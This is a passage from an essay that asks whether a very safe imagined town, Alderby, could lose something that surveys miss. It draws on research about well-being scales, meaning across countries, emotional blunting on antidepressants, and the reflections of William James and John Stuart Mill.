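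Ed Diener and colleagues validated the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in answers, which suggested that all five items measured the same thing. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores had a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from long interviews about how active they were and how much they still wanted to learn. That is adequate by the standards of the field, but it means the scale and the interviews shared only about 18% of their variation. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports closer agreement with other questionnaires, including correlations of 0.62 and 0.66 with Cantril's ladder. But two questionnaires can agree and both be wrong if people overlook the same things when answering them.

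Alexandrova and Haybron think the procedure is sensible in principle. Physicists refined the concept of temperature and the thermometer in a similar way, correcting each against the other. In practice, though, researchers can find almost any pattern of correlations plausible. A measure on which well-being depends mostly on money would probably pass, and so would one on which it depends mostly on relationships.

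Diener and colleagues found in 2010 that life evaluation was more strongly related to material prosperity than reported feelings were. Feelings had more to do with whether people had friends to count on, and whether they had learned something new or chosen how to spend their time the day before. Some researchers prefer life evaluation because it responds more to income and good government. A hedonist could reply that income and government may not affect well-being very much. Alexandrova and Haybron take neither side, but point out that statistics can't settle the disagreement.

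Another example is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a list of twenty mood words. People rate how strongly they feel each one, such as "alert", "attentive" or "determined". The list omits joy, sadness, anxiety, stress and tranquillity. Its designers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words, and a word like "attentive" can survive this process even if attentiveness matters little to anyone's happiness. The method also favours feelings that people can readily name. Vague background states such as stress and peace of mind are easy to overlook, so researchers risk measuring what is easy to identify instead of what matters to happiness.

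Alderby could make the same mistake with boredom. Suppose the council adds a question about whether residents have done anything daring this year, and the answers don't correlate with satisfaction, loneliness or depression. A statistician might drop the question for that reason, even though we would expect the same result if daring were a separate good that the dashboard had always missed. The same problem weakens the case for the satisfaction question, because none of the eleven items that Padgett and colleagues compared it with concerns excitement or variety.

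Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to explain, whenever they validate a scale, which theory of well-being makes the thing it measures important. They don't conclude that the existing scales are useless.

### Wanting only what is available

Even a well-designed satisfaction scale can mislead, because people may be satisfied for the wrong reasons. In the fable that gave Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to what is possible without the person noticing. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, and with trying two things and learning which is better. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available, while one learned from experience usually lasts.

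This gives the council a test for older residents. If a man who says he no longer cares about diving is first in the queue when the quarry opens for a weekend, his indifference was probably an adaptive preference. The test is less useful for Iris. She never wanted to dive, so she has no old desire to recover, and she may be nervous on the ledge only because she has never stood on one.

Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have far less than anyone in Alderby. A landless labourer or a wife with a domineering husband may learn to expect little and be grateful for it, so a satisfaction survey would make a serious deprivation look minor. Sen proposes looking instead at what people can do and be, such as whether they can read or live a long life.

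In a 2002 article on health, Amartya Sen compared Indian states. People in Kerala lived to about 74 on average, the longest in India, and had the highest rate of self-reported illness by a wide margin. Bihar had poor schools and clinics, and its people died much younger, but they reported the least illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that people with education and access to doctors are better at recognising that they are ill. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern in its first results. It lists self-rated physical health among Kenya's relative strengths and Sweden's relative weaknesses, although Swedes live far longer than Kenyans.

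Sen's argument doesn't show that contented people in Alderby are deprived, since the council provides most of the things his labourer lacks. In one respect it supports the council's case, because people should report more of their illnesses as they become healthier and better informed. If residents still report fewer days of illness than thirty years ago, their health may have improved by more than the dashboard shows.

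Sen could correct the survey answers because death records don't depend on what people expect. For other goods, the council could count what people do, such as how many residents have travelled alone or ended a quarrel without a mediator. Those counts might show that lives in Alderby have become narrower, for better or worse, even if nobody minds.

### When an 8 no longer means the same thing

A person's answer can also stay the same because the numbers now mean something different to her. This is easiest to see with the ladder, because each person decides what the top step stands for.

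Suppose Marta rates her life by how close it comes to the best life she can imagine, with the worst she can imagine at 0. At twenty-five, she could imagine touring with a theatre company or sailing a boat she had built herself. At fifty-five, the best life she can imagine is her present one with healthier knees. The units are invented, and the last row describes a Marta who became more ambitious instead.

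| | Best life she can imagine | Her actual life | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| At 55, with narrower hopes | 70 | 56 | 8 |
| At 55, with wider hopes | 120 | 96 | 8 |

Marta gives the same answer as before if her hopes have narrowed and her life has become 30% worse, or if her hopes have widened and her life has become 20% better.

A change in residents' standards could account for the whole rise in Alderby's average. People need some standard to answer the satisfaction question, even though it doesn't mention a best possible life. If the quality of life in Alderby stayed at 71 units while residents' idea of the best life fell from 100 to 91, their average answer would rise from 7.1 to 7.8 (71 ÷ 91 = 0.78). If their hopes had grown instead, the rise would understate how much their lives had improved.

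Narrower hopes may themselves be a loss, because imagination is part of a person's inner life. But at twenty-five Marta may also have romanticized touring, which is mostly travel by van.

Researchers can look for shifts in how people use the rating scale by asking respondents to rate the lives of a few imaginary people as well as their own. Suppose residents in year 0 gave a 6 to a healthy clerk who takes the same walk every evening, and residents in year 30 give her an 8. The later residents may be using the numbers differently, or people may have come to appreciate evening walks. Health researchers sometimes ask patients to rate an earlier period again by their present standards, which helps to separate these explanations but relies on patients' memories.

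### Meaning in rich and poor countries

One country can rank higher than another on life satisfaction but lower on meaning. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used a Gallup poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. People in wealthy countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained part of the difference in meaning, even when Oishi and Diener accounted for education, fertility and individualism.

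The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* describes this as a change over time, in which people lose a sense of meaning as their countries become richer. But Oishi and Diener compared different countries and didn't follow any of them as it grew richer, and countries such as Senegal and Sweden differ in more than wealth.

The flourishing study found a similar pattern among 202,898 people in 22 countries. Its main index is the average of twelve answers, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Without the financial questions, Indonesia had the highest average (8.47) and Japan the lowest (5.93), while Sweden and the United Kingdom were in the bottom five. *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World* also ranks Indonesia first on purpose and meaning, with Mexico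 second and the Philippines fourth.

VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relationship between meaning and national income "particularly striking", but they don't claim that income lowers meaning. Another possible explanation is that poorer people depend more on meaning for their happiness. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with money can buy pleasant experiences and pay others to do chores, whereas people without it have to rely on sources of happiness that cost little, such as family, religion and a sense of purpose. If so, rich people may report less meaning partly because they have other ways to be happy. That would still be a loss under Wolf's or Metz's theory of a meaningful life, though a hedonist might disagree.

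Adults in the study also reported on hardship in childhood. If safety took away something people need to find life meaningful, those who had struggled might report more meaning. People whose families had struggled financially did report more in the United States and Argentina, but adults who had been abused as children reported less almost everywhere. When countries were pooled, childhood abuse was associated with a score about a third of a point lower on the whole index, and growing up in comfort with a score about a fifth of a point higher. These findings rely on adults' memories of childhood, so they are weak evidence about causes, but they mostly favour protecting people.

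### Why the country comparisons are fragile

Religion poses a problem for measurement as well as explanation. One of the two meaning items in the flourishing index is "I understand my purpose in life". A believer whose church has told her what life is for can give this a 10, while a doubter who thinks about the question every night may give it a 4, even though the doubter's inner life is no poorer. The item measures people's confidence that they have an answer, which is only part of what people fear losing in a safe society.

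People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 on the whole index, and people who never went averaged 6.86. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that declining religion may largely explain why rich countries do worse on meaning and relationships than on money, and recommend reconsidering "spiritual pathways to well-being". Willen, Williamson and Walsh (2025), in *Who gets to define flourishing?*, want researchers to keep theology separate from social science when they measure flourishing and recommend policies. The correlation with attendance could come from belief, or from weekly contact with people who know them.

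Country averages are also hard to compare because "purpose" and "content" don't have exact equivalents in every language, and people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore warn against treating their averages as rankings. They checked whether Japan's low scores came only from a habit of choosing middle numbers. Japan also scored low on questions with just two possible answers, so that habit can't be the whole explanation.

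In Sen's comparison, people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar, although death rates show that they are healthier. Swedes could similarly report less meaning without having less if they have higher standards for what counts as a purpose. This is hard to check because there is no equivalent of death records for meaning.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems, because a person's language and culture don't usually change much in a year. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study*, which analyzed the first two waves, found that people's freedom to pursue what matters most to them was among the strongest predictors of how they were doing a year later. The size of such effects varied considerably between countries, but the finding is relevant to a town with many precautions, which may limit that freedom.

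The later waves are limited mainly by time and dropout. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two surveys were about fourteen months apart on average, far too short to observe a change like Alderby's. Of the people who began the study, 62.0% answered the second survey and 53.6% the third, though in Hong Kong only 12.9% answered the third. Those who missed the second survey were on average more than eight years younger than those who stayed. Their original scores were only 0.1 lower, but nobody knows how their lives went afterwards.

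### Interesting lives

A happy and meaningful life can still be dull. Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argued in 2022 that a psychologically rich life is another kind of good life, distinct from a happy or a meaningful one. Such a life contains varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things, and some of them are unpleasant. A bad love affair or a year of political upheaval may not make a person happier or serve any purpose of hers, but she may be glad in old age that her life included it.

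Oishi and colleagues have a questionnaire that measures psychological richness. Students who spent a term abroad described their lives as richer afterwards, but not as noticeably happier or more meaningful. Richness scores can therefore change when scores for happiness and meaning don't, which is what we would want from a measure of what might be missing in Alderby.

The researchers also asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy, a meaningful and a psychologically rich life. The happy life was the most popular, while between 7% and 17% chose the psychologically rich life, depending on the country. In another study, they asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

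So a sizeable minority care a great deal about richness. The rest may still value it, since someone who would give up variety before happiness can want both. This is the most direct survey evidence that a town could keep its people happy and still lack something they care about. It isn't evidence that safety causes the lack, because a term abroad is not especially dangerous and railings don't stop people from learning Arabic or having an unhappy love affair.

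### What people would give up for happiness

For a 2012 paper, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave 2,699 Americans a series of hypothetical choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them more well-being of the kind surveys measure. The answers matched about 83% of the time. When they differed, people's choices were also influenced by things such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness.

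In 2014, the team compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options. One choice might be between slightly more freedom and slightly less stress over the coming year. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect. People valued happiness and life satisfaction highly, but also family, health, security, freedom and living by their values.

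These results count against treating satisfaction as a summary of everything people want. But people may have chosen for reasons other than their own well-being, as they may when they refuse the experience machine. The choices were also hypothetical, and Benjamin's respondents, like other people, may be poor at predicting what a year of sleeping less would be like.

Security was among the aspects people valued highly. A town that consulted its residents this way could easily end up with a programme much like Alderby's.

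### When a neglected good gets its own scale

The sceptic has a good reply to most of this, which is that researchers now have scales for autonomy, meaning and richness, all of which critics used to call too subtle to measure. In the second round of the flourishing study, researchers also asked about the arts, experiences of beauty and how much people valued different aspects of flourishing. VanderWeele says in Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* that "the question is no longer whether flourishing can be measured." The sceptic can therefore ask anyone who thinks Alderby has lost something to name it and write a survey question about it. If scores on that question haven't fallen, the critic should consider whether she was wrong.

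History supports her view, and anyone who claims that a loss is unmeasurable should have tried to measure it first. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova agrees that well-being is measurable in principle once researchers have defined it for a particular group. Her example is unaccompanied refugee children, who are all different but all need safety, food and care, and whose well-being is very low without them. It is harder to say what the equivalent needs are for people who already have all three, like most residents of Alderby.

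A new scale would also be limited by its questions. Alderby could ask residents whether their lives are interesting and get the same high average from people who have never known any other kind of life. If the council then gave bonuses to the streets with the highest scores, Goodhart's law would apply to those scores too.

### What more scales cannot settle

Even if Alderby accurately measured every good anyone could think of, it would still have to decide how much each one counts. The flourishing study shows how much can depend on this decision. In its twelve-question index, the two financial questions make up a sixth of the score. Mexico averages 8.19 on the other ten questions and 7.64 on all twelve, so it must average about 4.9 on the financial two. Sweden averages 7.04 on the ten and, by the same arithmetic, about 7.4 on the financial two.

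The index ranks Mexico above Sweden with the financial questions counting for 17% of the total, as they do now, but Sweden would overtake Mexico if they counted for more than about 31%. Surveying more Mexicans and Swedes about their circumstances could not show that 17% is the right share and 35% is wrong. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls statements that depend on a standard of what makes a life go well "mixed claims". "Well-being is higher in Mexico" is one, because it depends on such a standard as well as on what Mexicans and Swedes reported. She thinks scientists should keep making mixed claims but need rules for doing so legitimately.

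Benjamin's method bases the weights on people's own trade-offs. Suppose that in Alderby satisfaction has risen by 0.7 points and psychological richness has fallen by 1. If residents care half as much about a point of richness as about a point of satisfaction, the town has gained 0.2 overall (0.7 − 0.5). If they care equally about both, it has lost 0.3. But older and younger residents, whose opposite biases are also a problem for Mill's test, might weight the two differently. The council would have to decide whose weights to use before it could say whether the town was better off.

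Some losses might also leave no trace in anyone's answers. Iris can't report missing a kind of summer she has never heard of. She could spend a month in a town with a quarry, but if her answers stayed the same and she showed no sign of wanting to go back, a survey couldn't settle whether she had lost anything. Those results would fit either view, so both someone who believed she had lost something and a sceptic would need an argument about what is good for people.

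## Treatments that reduce distress and flatten feeling

Psychiatrists have seen a small version of Alderby's problem among patients who take antidepressants. Researchers judge these drugs mainly by how far patients' scores fall on a scale of depressive symptoms. Some patients whose scores improve say they also feel less joy, affection and excitement than they did before they became ill. Psychiatrists call this emotional blunting, a weakening of both pleasant and painful feelings.

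### What patients told interviewers

In 2009, researchers at the University of Oxford published the first systematic study of how patients describe the effect. They interviewed 38 people who had taken selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, and read 272 posts on internet forums. Everyone they interviewed said they felt painful emotions less strongly or less often on the drug, and almost everyone said the same about pleasant ones. Some couldn't cry when they thought they should. Many felt distant from their family and friends, and a few linked their numbness to thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

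Twenty-one of the 38 people scored 13 or less on the Beck Depression Inventory, which counts as minimal depression. *Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes* (2009), a supplement to the study, lists each person's score beside their quotations. A man who scored 7 missed being deeply moved by scenery, and another who scored 5 no longer got excited before a holiday. A woman who scored 2 compared herself to "a blank slate" and said this was quite different from depression, when guilt had filled her mind. Depression scales usually include questions about loss of pleasure, so they detect some blunting, but a doctor who looked only at these three scores would have thought all three people were doing well.

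One woman realised that her feelings had been flattened only when she stopped taking her tablets. She said she had "skated over so much in life". Her husband told her that for a long time there had been no excitement in her voice when she said she was looking forward to things.

The interviews included only people who believed an SSRI had given them unwanted emotional symptoms, so they can't show how common emotional blunting is or whether the drugs cause it.

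### How common it is

The researchers turned patients' complaints into a questionnaire and tested it on 207 patients. Factor analysis sorted the answers into four groups: weaker emotions in general, weaker positive emotions, detachment from other people, and no longer caring about things. Because the questions came from patients' own complaints, they were less likely to miss what mattered to patients than a statistically shortened list of mood words.

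Goodwin, Price and colleagues used the questionnaire in an online survey in Canada, the United States and Britain (*Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, 2017). Of 669 people who were taking one antidepressant and were at most mildly depressed, 310 (46%) reported blunting.

This figure depends heavily on the screening question. Respondents had to say how far they had been experiencing "emotional effects of your antidepressant", and the examples included a lack of negative emotions, so someone who was simply glad to feel less anxious could have said yes. Of the 310 people with blunting, 37% thought it made their daily lives worse, 38% thought it made them better, and the rest were neutral. So 114 of the 669, or 17%, had blunting they considered bad for them.

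Fewer people mention emotional blunting when nobody suggests it. *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses* reports how 1,283 patients and 40 health professionals answered an open question about side effects. Emotional numbing was the most common answer not already on the researchers' list, but only 154 people (11.6%) gave it. In *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, De las Cuevas (2026) reviews estimates that mostly range from about 40% to over 60%, and warns that surveys may exaggerate because people with a complaint are more likely to respond.

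### Drug or depression?

Depression can also flatten feeling, so a patient may blame her tablets for numbness that is a remaining symptom of depression. In Goodwin and colleagues' survey, people with more depressive symptoms tended to have higher blunting scores (correlation 0.52).

Patients disagree about what causes emotional blunting. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, surveyed 752 people with blunting in Brazil, Canada and Spain. Of the 452 in remission, 44% agreed that their antidepressant was preventing them from feeling their emotions in some way. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* cites what appears to be the same survey as finding that about 56% of patients blamed their depression. Some patients evidently blamed both the drug and the depression.

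Goodwin and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by comparing 140 treated patients who had few depressive symptoms with 150 people who had recovered and stopped taking antidepressants. Blunting scores averaged 35 out of 80 in the treated patients and 26 in the recovered group. The researchers interpret this difference as evidence of a link between blunting and medication.

But the treated group included only people who had already reported blunting, while the recovered group included people with and without it. If scores among all treated patients followed a bell curve with the same average and spread as the recovered group's, the highest-scoring 46% would average about 39, more than the 35 that Goodwin and colleagues found. A screening question wouldn't identify the highest scorers so precisely, but selection could still explain most or all of the gap.

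Randomised trials avoid this problem because patients don't choose their drug. *Efficacy of agomelatine and escitalopram on depression, subjective sleep and emotional experiences* compared the SSRI escitalopram with agomelatine, an antidepressant that works differently. Both drugs relieved depression about equally well, but 60% of patients on escitalopram felt that their emotions lacked intensity, compared with 28% on agomelatine. However, only 45 of the 324 patients completed the questionnaire on emotional blunting.

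A larger trial did not find this difference. Servier's *Effects of agomelatine versus escitalopram on emotional experiences in outpatients* (2015) reports results for 398 depressed patients, who took one drug or the other for up to 24 weeks without knowing which. Their blunting scores averaged about 60 before treatment, then fell by 28 points on escitalopram and 26 on agomelatine. The result is more credible because Servier makes agomelatine and presumably wanted it to do better.

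The typical patient in this trial therefore had more feeling after treatment than before. The trial had no placebo group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement was due to the drugs, and some patients may have become more blunted even though the average improved. But the result is still strong evidence against the idea that treatment usually leaves depressed people with a narrower emotional life than their illness did.

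### Escitalopram in healthy volunteers

Goodwin and colleagues suggested testing antidepressants on healthy volunteers, who have no depression that could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave 32 people 20 milligrams of escitalopram a day and 34 people a placebo, for an average of about 26 days. They matched the groups for age, sex and IQ, and neither the volunteers nor the investigators knew who was taking the drug.

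| What they tested | Escitalopram group compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Repeating a choice that had just brought a reward | Less likely |
| Using feedback to find the better option when the rule can change | Less sensitive to reward and punishment in a computer model, but no difference on the standard measures |
| How fast people learned from reward or punishment | No difference |
| Attention, memory, flexibility and self-restraint | No difference |
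| Recognising emotions, moral judgement, bargaining and gambling | No difference |
| Sexual function | More difficulty reaching orgasm |

Reinforcement sensitivity, the quantity that fell in both learning tasks, is how strongly past rewards and punishments influence a person's next choice. In a common model of such choices, someone picks the better of two options with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where *d* is the difference between the values she has learned for them and β is her sensitivity. If *d* is 0.5, a person with a β of 4 picks the better option 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 2 picks it 73% of the time. Both have learned the same thing, but it matters less to what the second person does. (These numbers are invented.)

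This resembles what patients describe, and Langley and colleagues cautiously suggest it may be part of the explanation. But responding less to rewards in a computer task is not the same as enjoying a holiday less, and the groups did not differ significantly on mood questionnaires.

The volunteers may also have partly guessed what they were taking. At the end, 53% of the escitalopram group thought they had received the drug, compared with about 16% of the placebo group. Langley and colleagues point out that 53% is no better than chance, but if the volunteers had known nothing, the two percentages should have been similar. Still, it is hard to see why guessing correctly would change reinforcement sensitivity but not memory or attention.

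*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) reports brain scans of 64 volunteers doing a different learning task. Those on escitalopram learned less from punishment, and one region of their brains was less active when they could win rewards. The volunteers seem to come from the same experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation.

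The people interviewed felt a change, but its cause is uncertain. The experiment shows that a drug caused a change, though the participants may not have felt it. Together, the interviews and the experiment make it likely that SSRIs blunt some patients' emotions, but they don't show how many patients are affected.

### Why many patients accept the exchange

Depression can be so painful that some flatness is worth accepting for relief. One of the Oxford interviewees compared depression to cycling over cobblestones and said his medication cushioned him. Another said her tablets blunted her emotions, but not enough to make her prefer depression. A mother who became less irritable on fluoxetine thought her relationship with her son had been wonderful while she took it. A woman with an anxiety disorder found decisions clearer on her medication than when she was well without it.

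Others want their full range of feeling back. One woman taking fluoxetine imagined a switch that would turn off all her lows along with her excitement and hilarity. She thought people would refuse to press it, although about half the participants in an earlier experiment accepted a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, 40% of the patients in remission had stopped or considered stopping their antidepressant because of its emotional effects. Patients interviewed for *What helps and what hinders antidepressant discontinuation?* called blunting especially burdensome, but many kept taking the drugs because they worked.

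De las Cuevas argues that the same patient may welcome emotional blunting in a crisis and resent it a year later. The invented case of Ruth shows why both reactions can be reasonable. She has been well on her medication for a year and is deciding whether to stop taking it. The table gives ratings of her feelings from 0 to 10.

| Ruth's situation | Pleasant feelings | Painful feelings |
|---|---|---|
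| Stays on the medication | 5 | 2 |
| Stops and stays well | 8 | 3 |
| Stops and becomes depressed again | 2 | 8 |

The drug lowers Ruth's pleasant feeling by 3 points if she would stay well without it, and raises it by 3 if she would relapse. She doesn't know which would happen. If her risk of relapse is 40%, stopping would give her expected scores of 5.6 for pleasant feelings (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2) and 5.0 for painful ones, and she has good reason to stay on the drug. If the risk is only 10%, the expected scores would be 7.4 and 3.5, and she might sensibly stop.

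De las Cuevas warns that doctors who mistake emotional blunting for leftover depression may raise the dose. If the drug is causing the blunting, a higher dose could make it worse.

### From patients to a town

Alderby's yearly depression screening could miss a similar change. If some residents' feelings weakened, fewer might report sadness or guilt, and the council would publish the result as an improvement. Blunting is good evidence that an unmeasured loss can accompany a better score, though the interviews are stronger evidence that this happens to some people than that a drug causes it. Researchers can overlook such a loss because they are looking for something else. *The Conundrum of Antidepressant-Induced Anhedonia*, written in 2025 from the perspectives of a patient and a psychologist, points out that many studies have examined whether antidepressants restore pleasure, but few have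 examined whether long use can reduce it.

But the loss could be measured. Patients described it, and within a few years researchers had a questionnaire for it. Patients also felt it, since their complaint was about how life felt. Even the woman who noticed only after she stopped had been living through flatter days. Langley and colleagues measured a weaker response to rewards in the volunteers, but this may have made no difference to their experience, and nothing suggests that it was bad for them in itself.

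The comparison with a whole town is limited because an antidepressant acts on a person's brain, whereas most of Alderby's precautions change people's surroundings. The man who missed being moved by scenery still had the scenery, but a teenager in Alderby may be able to feel as much terror and delight as anyone and have fewer occasions to feel them. She could therefore get a healthy score on the blunting questionnaire and still be missing something.

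Patients can also compare life on a drug with life off it, and their doctors can change the dose. They live among people with ordinary feelings, who may notice the change, as that woman's husband did. Iris, who was born long after the programme began, has no earlier self to compare with, and her friends grew up the same way. De las Cuevas reports that antidepressant use in the mostly rich OECD countries rose by about 50% between 2011 and 2021. Part of the rise comes from people taking the drugs for longer, and many users don't report blunting, so the increase doesn't mean that whole populations have become blunted.

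Patients' willingness to accept emotional blunting is a poor guide to what a town should accept. Ruth gets both the relief and the flatness, and she is treating an illness, unlike the citizens who take *soma* in *Brave New World*. Most people in Alderby would never have had a fatal accident. The programme has reduced each resident's yearly risk of dying from an injury by about 1 in 2,400, and has also reduced smaller harms, but any dullness it causes could affect every resident every day. Someone could reasonably accept dulled feelings to escape severe depression but refuse the same dullness for a reduction in risk of that size.

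## Reports from real places and lives made safe

Healthy people can also find a safe place dull. In July 1896 the American psychologist William James spent about a week at the Chautauqua Assembly, a summer community for education and religion on a lake in western New York, and was delighted to leave. He described the visit in "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture he published in 1899.

### A week at Chautauqua

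James found a town of many thousands of people in a forest. It had a college, model schools, clubhouses for the churches, every kind of sport, daily lectures, a chorus of seven hundred and soda fountains that ran constantly. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He saw it as a small sample of what reformers hoped to make of the whole world. But once he left, he caught himself saying he was relieved to get away from "this atrocious harmlessness of all things".

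He decided he had been missing struggle. He thought people want to see good and evil still fighting, and at Chautauqua good had won so completely that no trace of a battle remained. For a while he feared the rest of the world was going the same way, since every civilised country was pursuing the same security and order.

James changed his mind on the train to Buffalo, when he saw a man working high on the iron frame of a building. He says he had been judging life "with the eyes of a remote spectator", looking for the heroism of romances and overlooking the courage that people needed every day in mines, on freight trains and on the decks of ships.

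This answers only part of his complaint. The man on the iron frame was good evidence that heroism hadn't disappeared from America. But he needed courage because he could fall, and a council like Alderby's would put a net under him. If people could be heroic only on high buildings and in mines, a safe society would have less heroism.

James makes a more useful concession later in the lecture, which is in Project Gutenberg's *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*. He saw little moral effort at Chautauqua, but is sure that its people had "some inner stress" that a visitor couldn't see. Even in a safe town, it takes courage to nurse a dying husband or stop drinking.

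He also denies that hardship is enough to make a life significant. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings at West Point. Wyckoff wrote that he and the other men took no pride in the work and longed for the signal to stop. James concludes that a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. He ends by warning his audience not to expect social reform to make much difference to whether lives are significant. Iris could meet both conditions by spending ten years learning to write string quartets, because the council that can protect her from drowning can't ensure that the quartets will be good.

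James describes the week rather differently in his letters to his wife, published in *The Letters of William James, Vol. 2* (1920). In the lecture, Chautauqua is a paradise "without a tear" and he stays because its charm holds him spellbound, but in the letters he is there to lecture. He meets a former soldier full of religious melancholy and a woman who tells him at length about her mental illness, and then remarks that life is heroic indeed. He also learns to bake bread, and calls the week "a real success". So he had already come across distress and heroism in Chautauqua before he saw the man on the building, but he left them out of the lecture.

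Two days after his last letter from Chautauqua, William James wrote that he would welcome a murder, or anything else that broke the monotony. Soon afterwards he added that even an Armenian massacre would be an agreeable change, and he used a version of the remark in his lecture. Mobs and soldiers in the Ottoman Empire had killed tens of thousands of Armenians in the previous two years, and the survivors would not have preferred those killings to monotony.

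James also wondered how the younger Vincents, whose family ran the Assembly, could stand the place when they had such spirit. Evidently they could, and he gives a good explanation of his mistake in a companion lecture, *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*. He argues that we are each so absorbed in our own concerns that we fail to see what makes other people's lives significant to them, and that our opinions of those lives are often stupid and unjust. This is a reason to distrust his contempt for Chautauqua, and equally his admiration for labourers, whom he was watching from a train.

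Chautauqua was also a holiday for most of the people he met. Many were teachers, who presumably had enough strain during the rest of the year. A visiting professor's boredom during a week of ease is weak evidence of what thirty years of it would do to a town.

### An army against nature

James still thought that a peaceful society would need to replace something war had provided. *The Moral Equivalent of War* (James, 1910), based on a speech he gave in 1906, opens with the American Civil War. He thinks hardly any Americans would erase the war from history and put a peaceful settlement in its place, even if they could, but that all of them would refuse to start another civil war to gain a similar heritage.

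These answers can be consistent, because people can value what came out of a danger without wanting to go through it again, as an old man in Alderby may value his summers at the quarry.

James was a pacifist, but he thought defenders of war had one good point in fearing that permanent peace would make people soft. He agreed that a life with no use for hardihood would be contemptible. He complained that pacifists had talked only about the horror and expense of war, which its defenders already admitted. He proposed conscripting all young people for several years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would mine coal, wash dishes, build roads and tunnels, go out with the fishing fleets in December and put up the frames of skyscrapers. This would toughen them and share out hard work that fell on some people only because they had been born poor.

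James's proposal separates discipline, effort and service from killing but not from danger, since more than 3,000 American coal miners died at work in 1907 alone. Alderby's council could approve of the dishwashing and the road-building, but it would have to forbid the mining and the winter fishing. The remaining work would be enough if people miss hard work that others depend on. James points out that priests and doctors learn a similar discipline without going to war. But if people miss danger itself, the council could offer them only a weaker version of it.

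Conscription would also take away some of the self-direction that critics of safe societies usually want to protect. *A Call to Arms?* argues that the heroism in James's essay on conscription complements the respect for other people's lives in his *On a Certain Blindness*, though the two seem at first to clash. James was describing what he hoped such service would do, and had no results to report.

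### Mill's question to himself

John Stuart Mill worried about a successfully reformed society seventy years before James did. In the autumn of 1826, Mill was twenty and had devoted his life to improving the world. He recalls in his *Autobiography* that he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if every reform he hoped for could take effect at that moment. His answer was "No!", and he felt he had nothing left to live for. He kept working and giving speeches out of habit, but doubted he could bear to live like this for more than a year.

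Within about six months, Mill read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel about the death of Marmontel's father. In it Marmontel, then a boy, promises his family that he will take the place of everything they have lost. Mill burst into tears, and was relieved to find that he could still feel something. He gradually began to enjoy ordinary things again, though he had several relapses.

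Mill had come to fear that the problem wasn't only his. If reformers succeeded and everyone became free and comfortable, people might stop enjoying life because struggle and privation no longer sustained their pleasures. He also worried that composers would run out of tunes. He found an answer to his fear about reform in William Wordsworth's poems, which he read in the autumn of 1828. They gave him a pleasure in nature and feeling that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and would grow richer with every improvement in people's lives.

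Mill's "No!" is weak evidence that a reformed world would be joyless. He writes that he was already in a "dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, and a depressed person might well have given the same answer about any good news. He was also the wrong person to ask, because a reformer loses his occupation when all his reforms succeed. A child who worked fourteen hours a day in a factory in 1826 would surely have wanted shorter hours.

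His recovery is better evidence because it actually happened. He regained his pleasure by reading and looking at scenery, with no more struggle or danger in his life than before. It is still only one case, written up many years later, and depression often lifts by itself. The passage that made him cry was also about a bereavement, so perhaps he did need hardship, even if it was someone else's. But people in Alderby still lose their fathers, and a safe society can keep its sad books.

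The crisis also convinced Mill that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as the good of others or an art. He wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so". The council asks everyone in Alderby much the same question once a year, which probably does no damage. A more serious concern is that a town whose only common purpose is to reduce harm will have less for people to work on together as it succeeds. Its residents would then have to find other purposes, as Mill did.

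### The dignity of risk

People who live in institutions usually can't walk away from what bores them, as James and Mill could. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) argued that staff were overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities (the title uses the ordinary term of the time). Robert Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha and had travelled around Sweden and Denmark to see how services there let people take normal risks.

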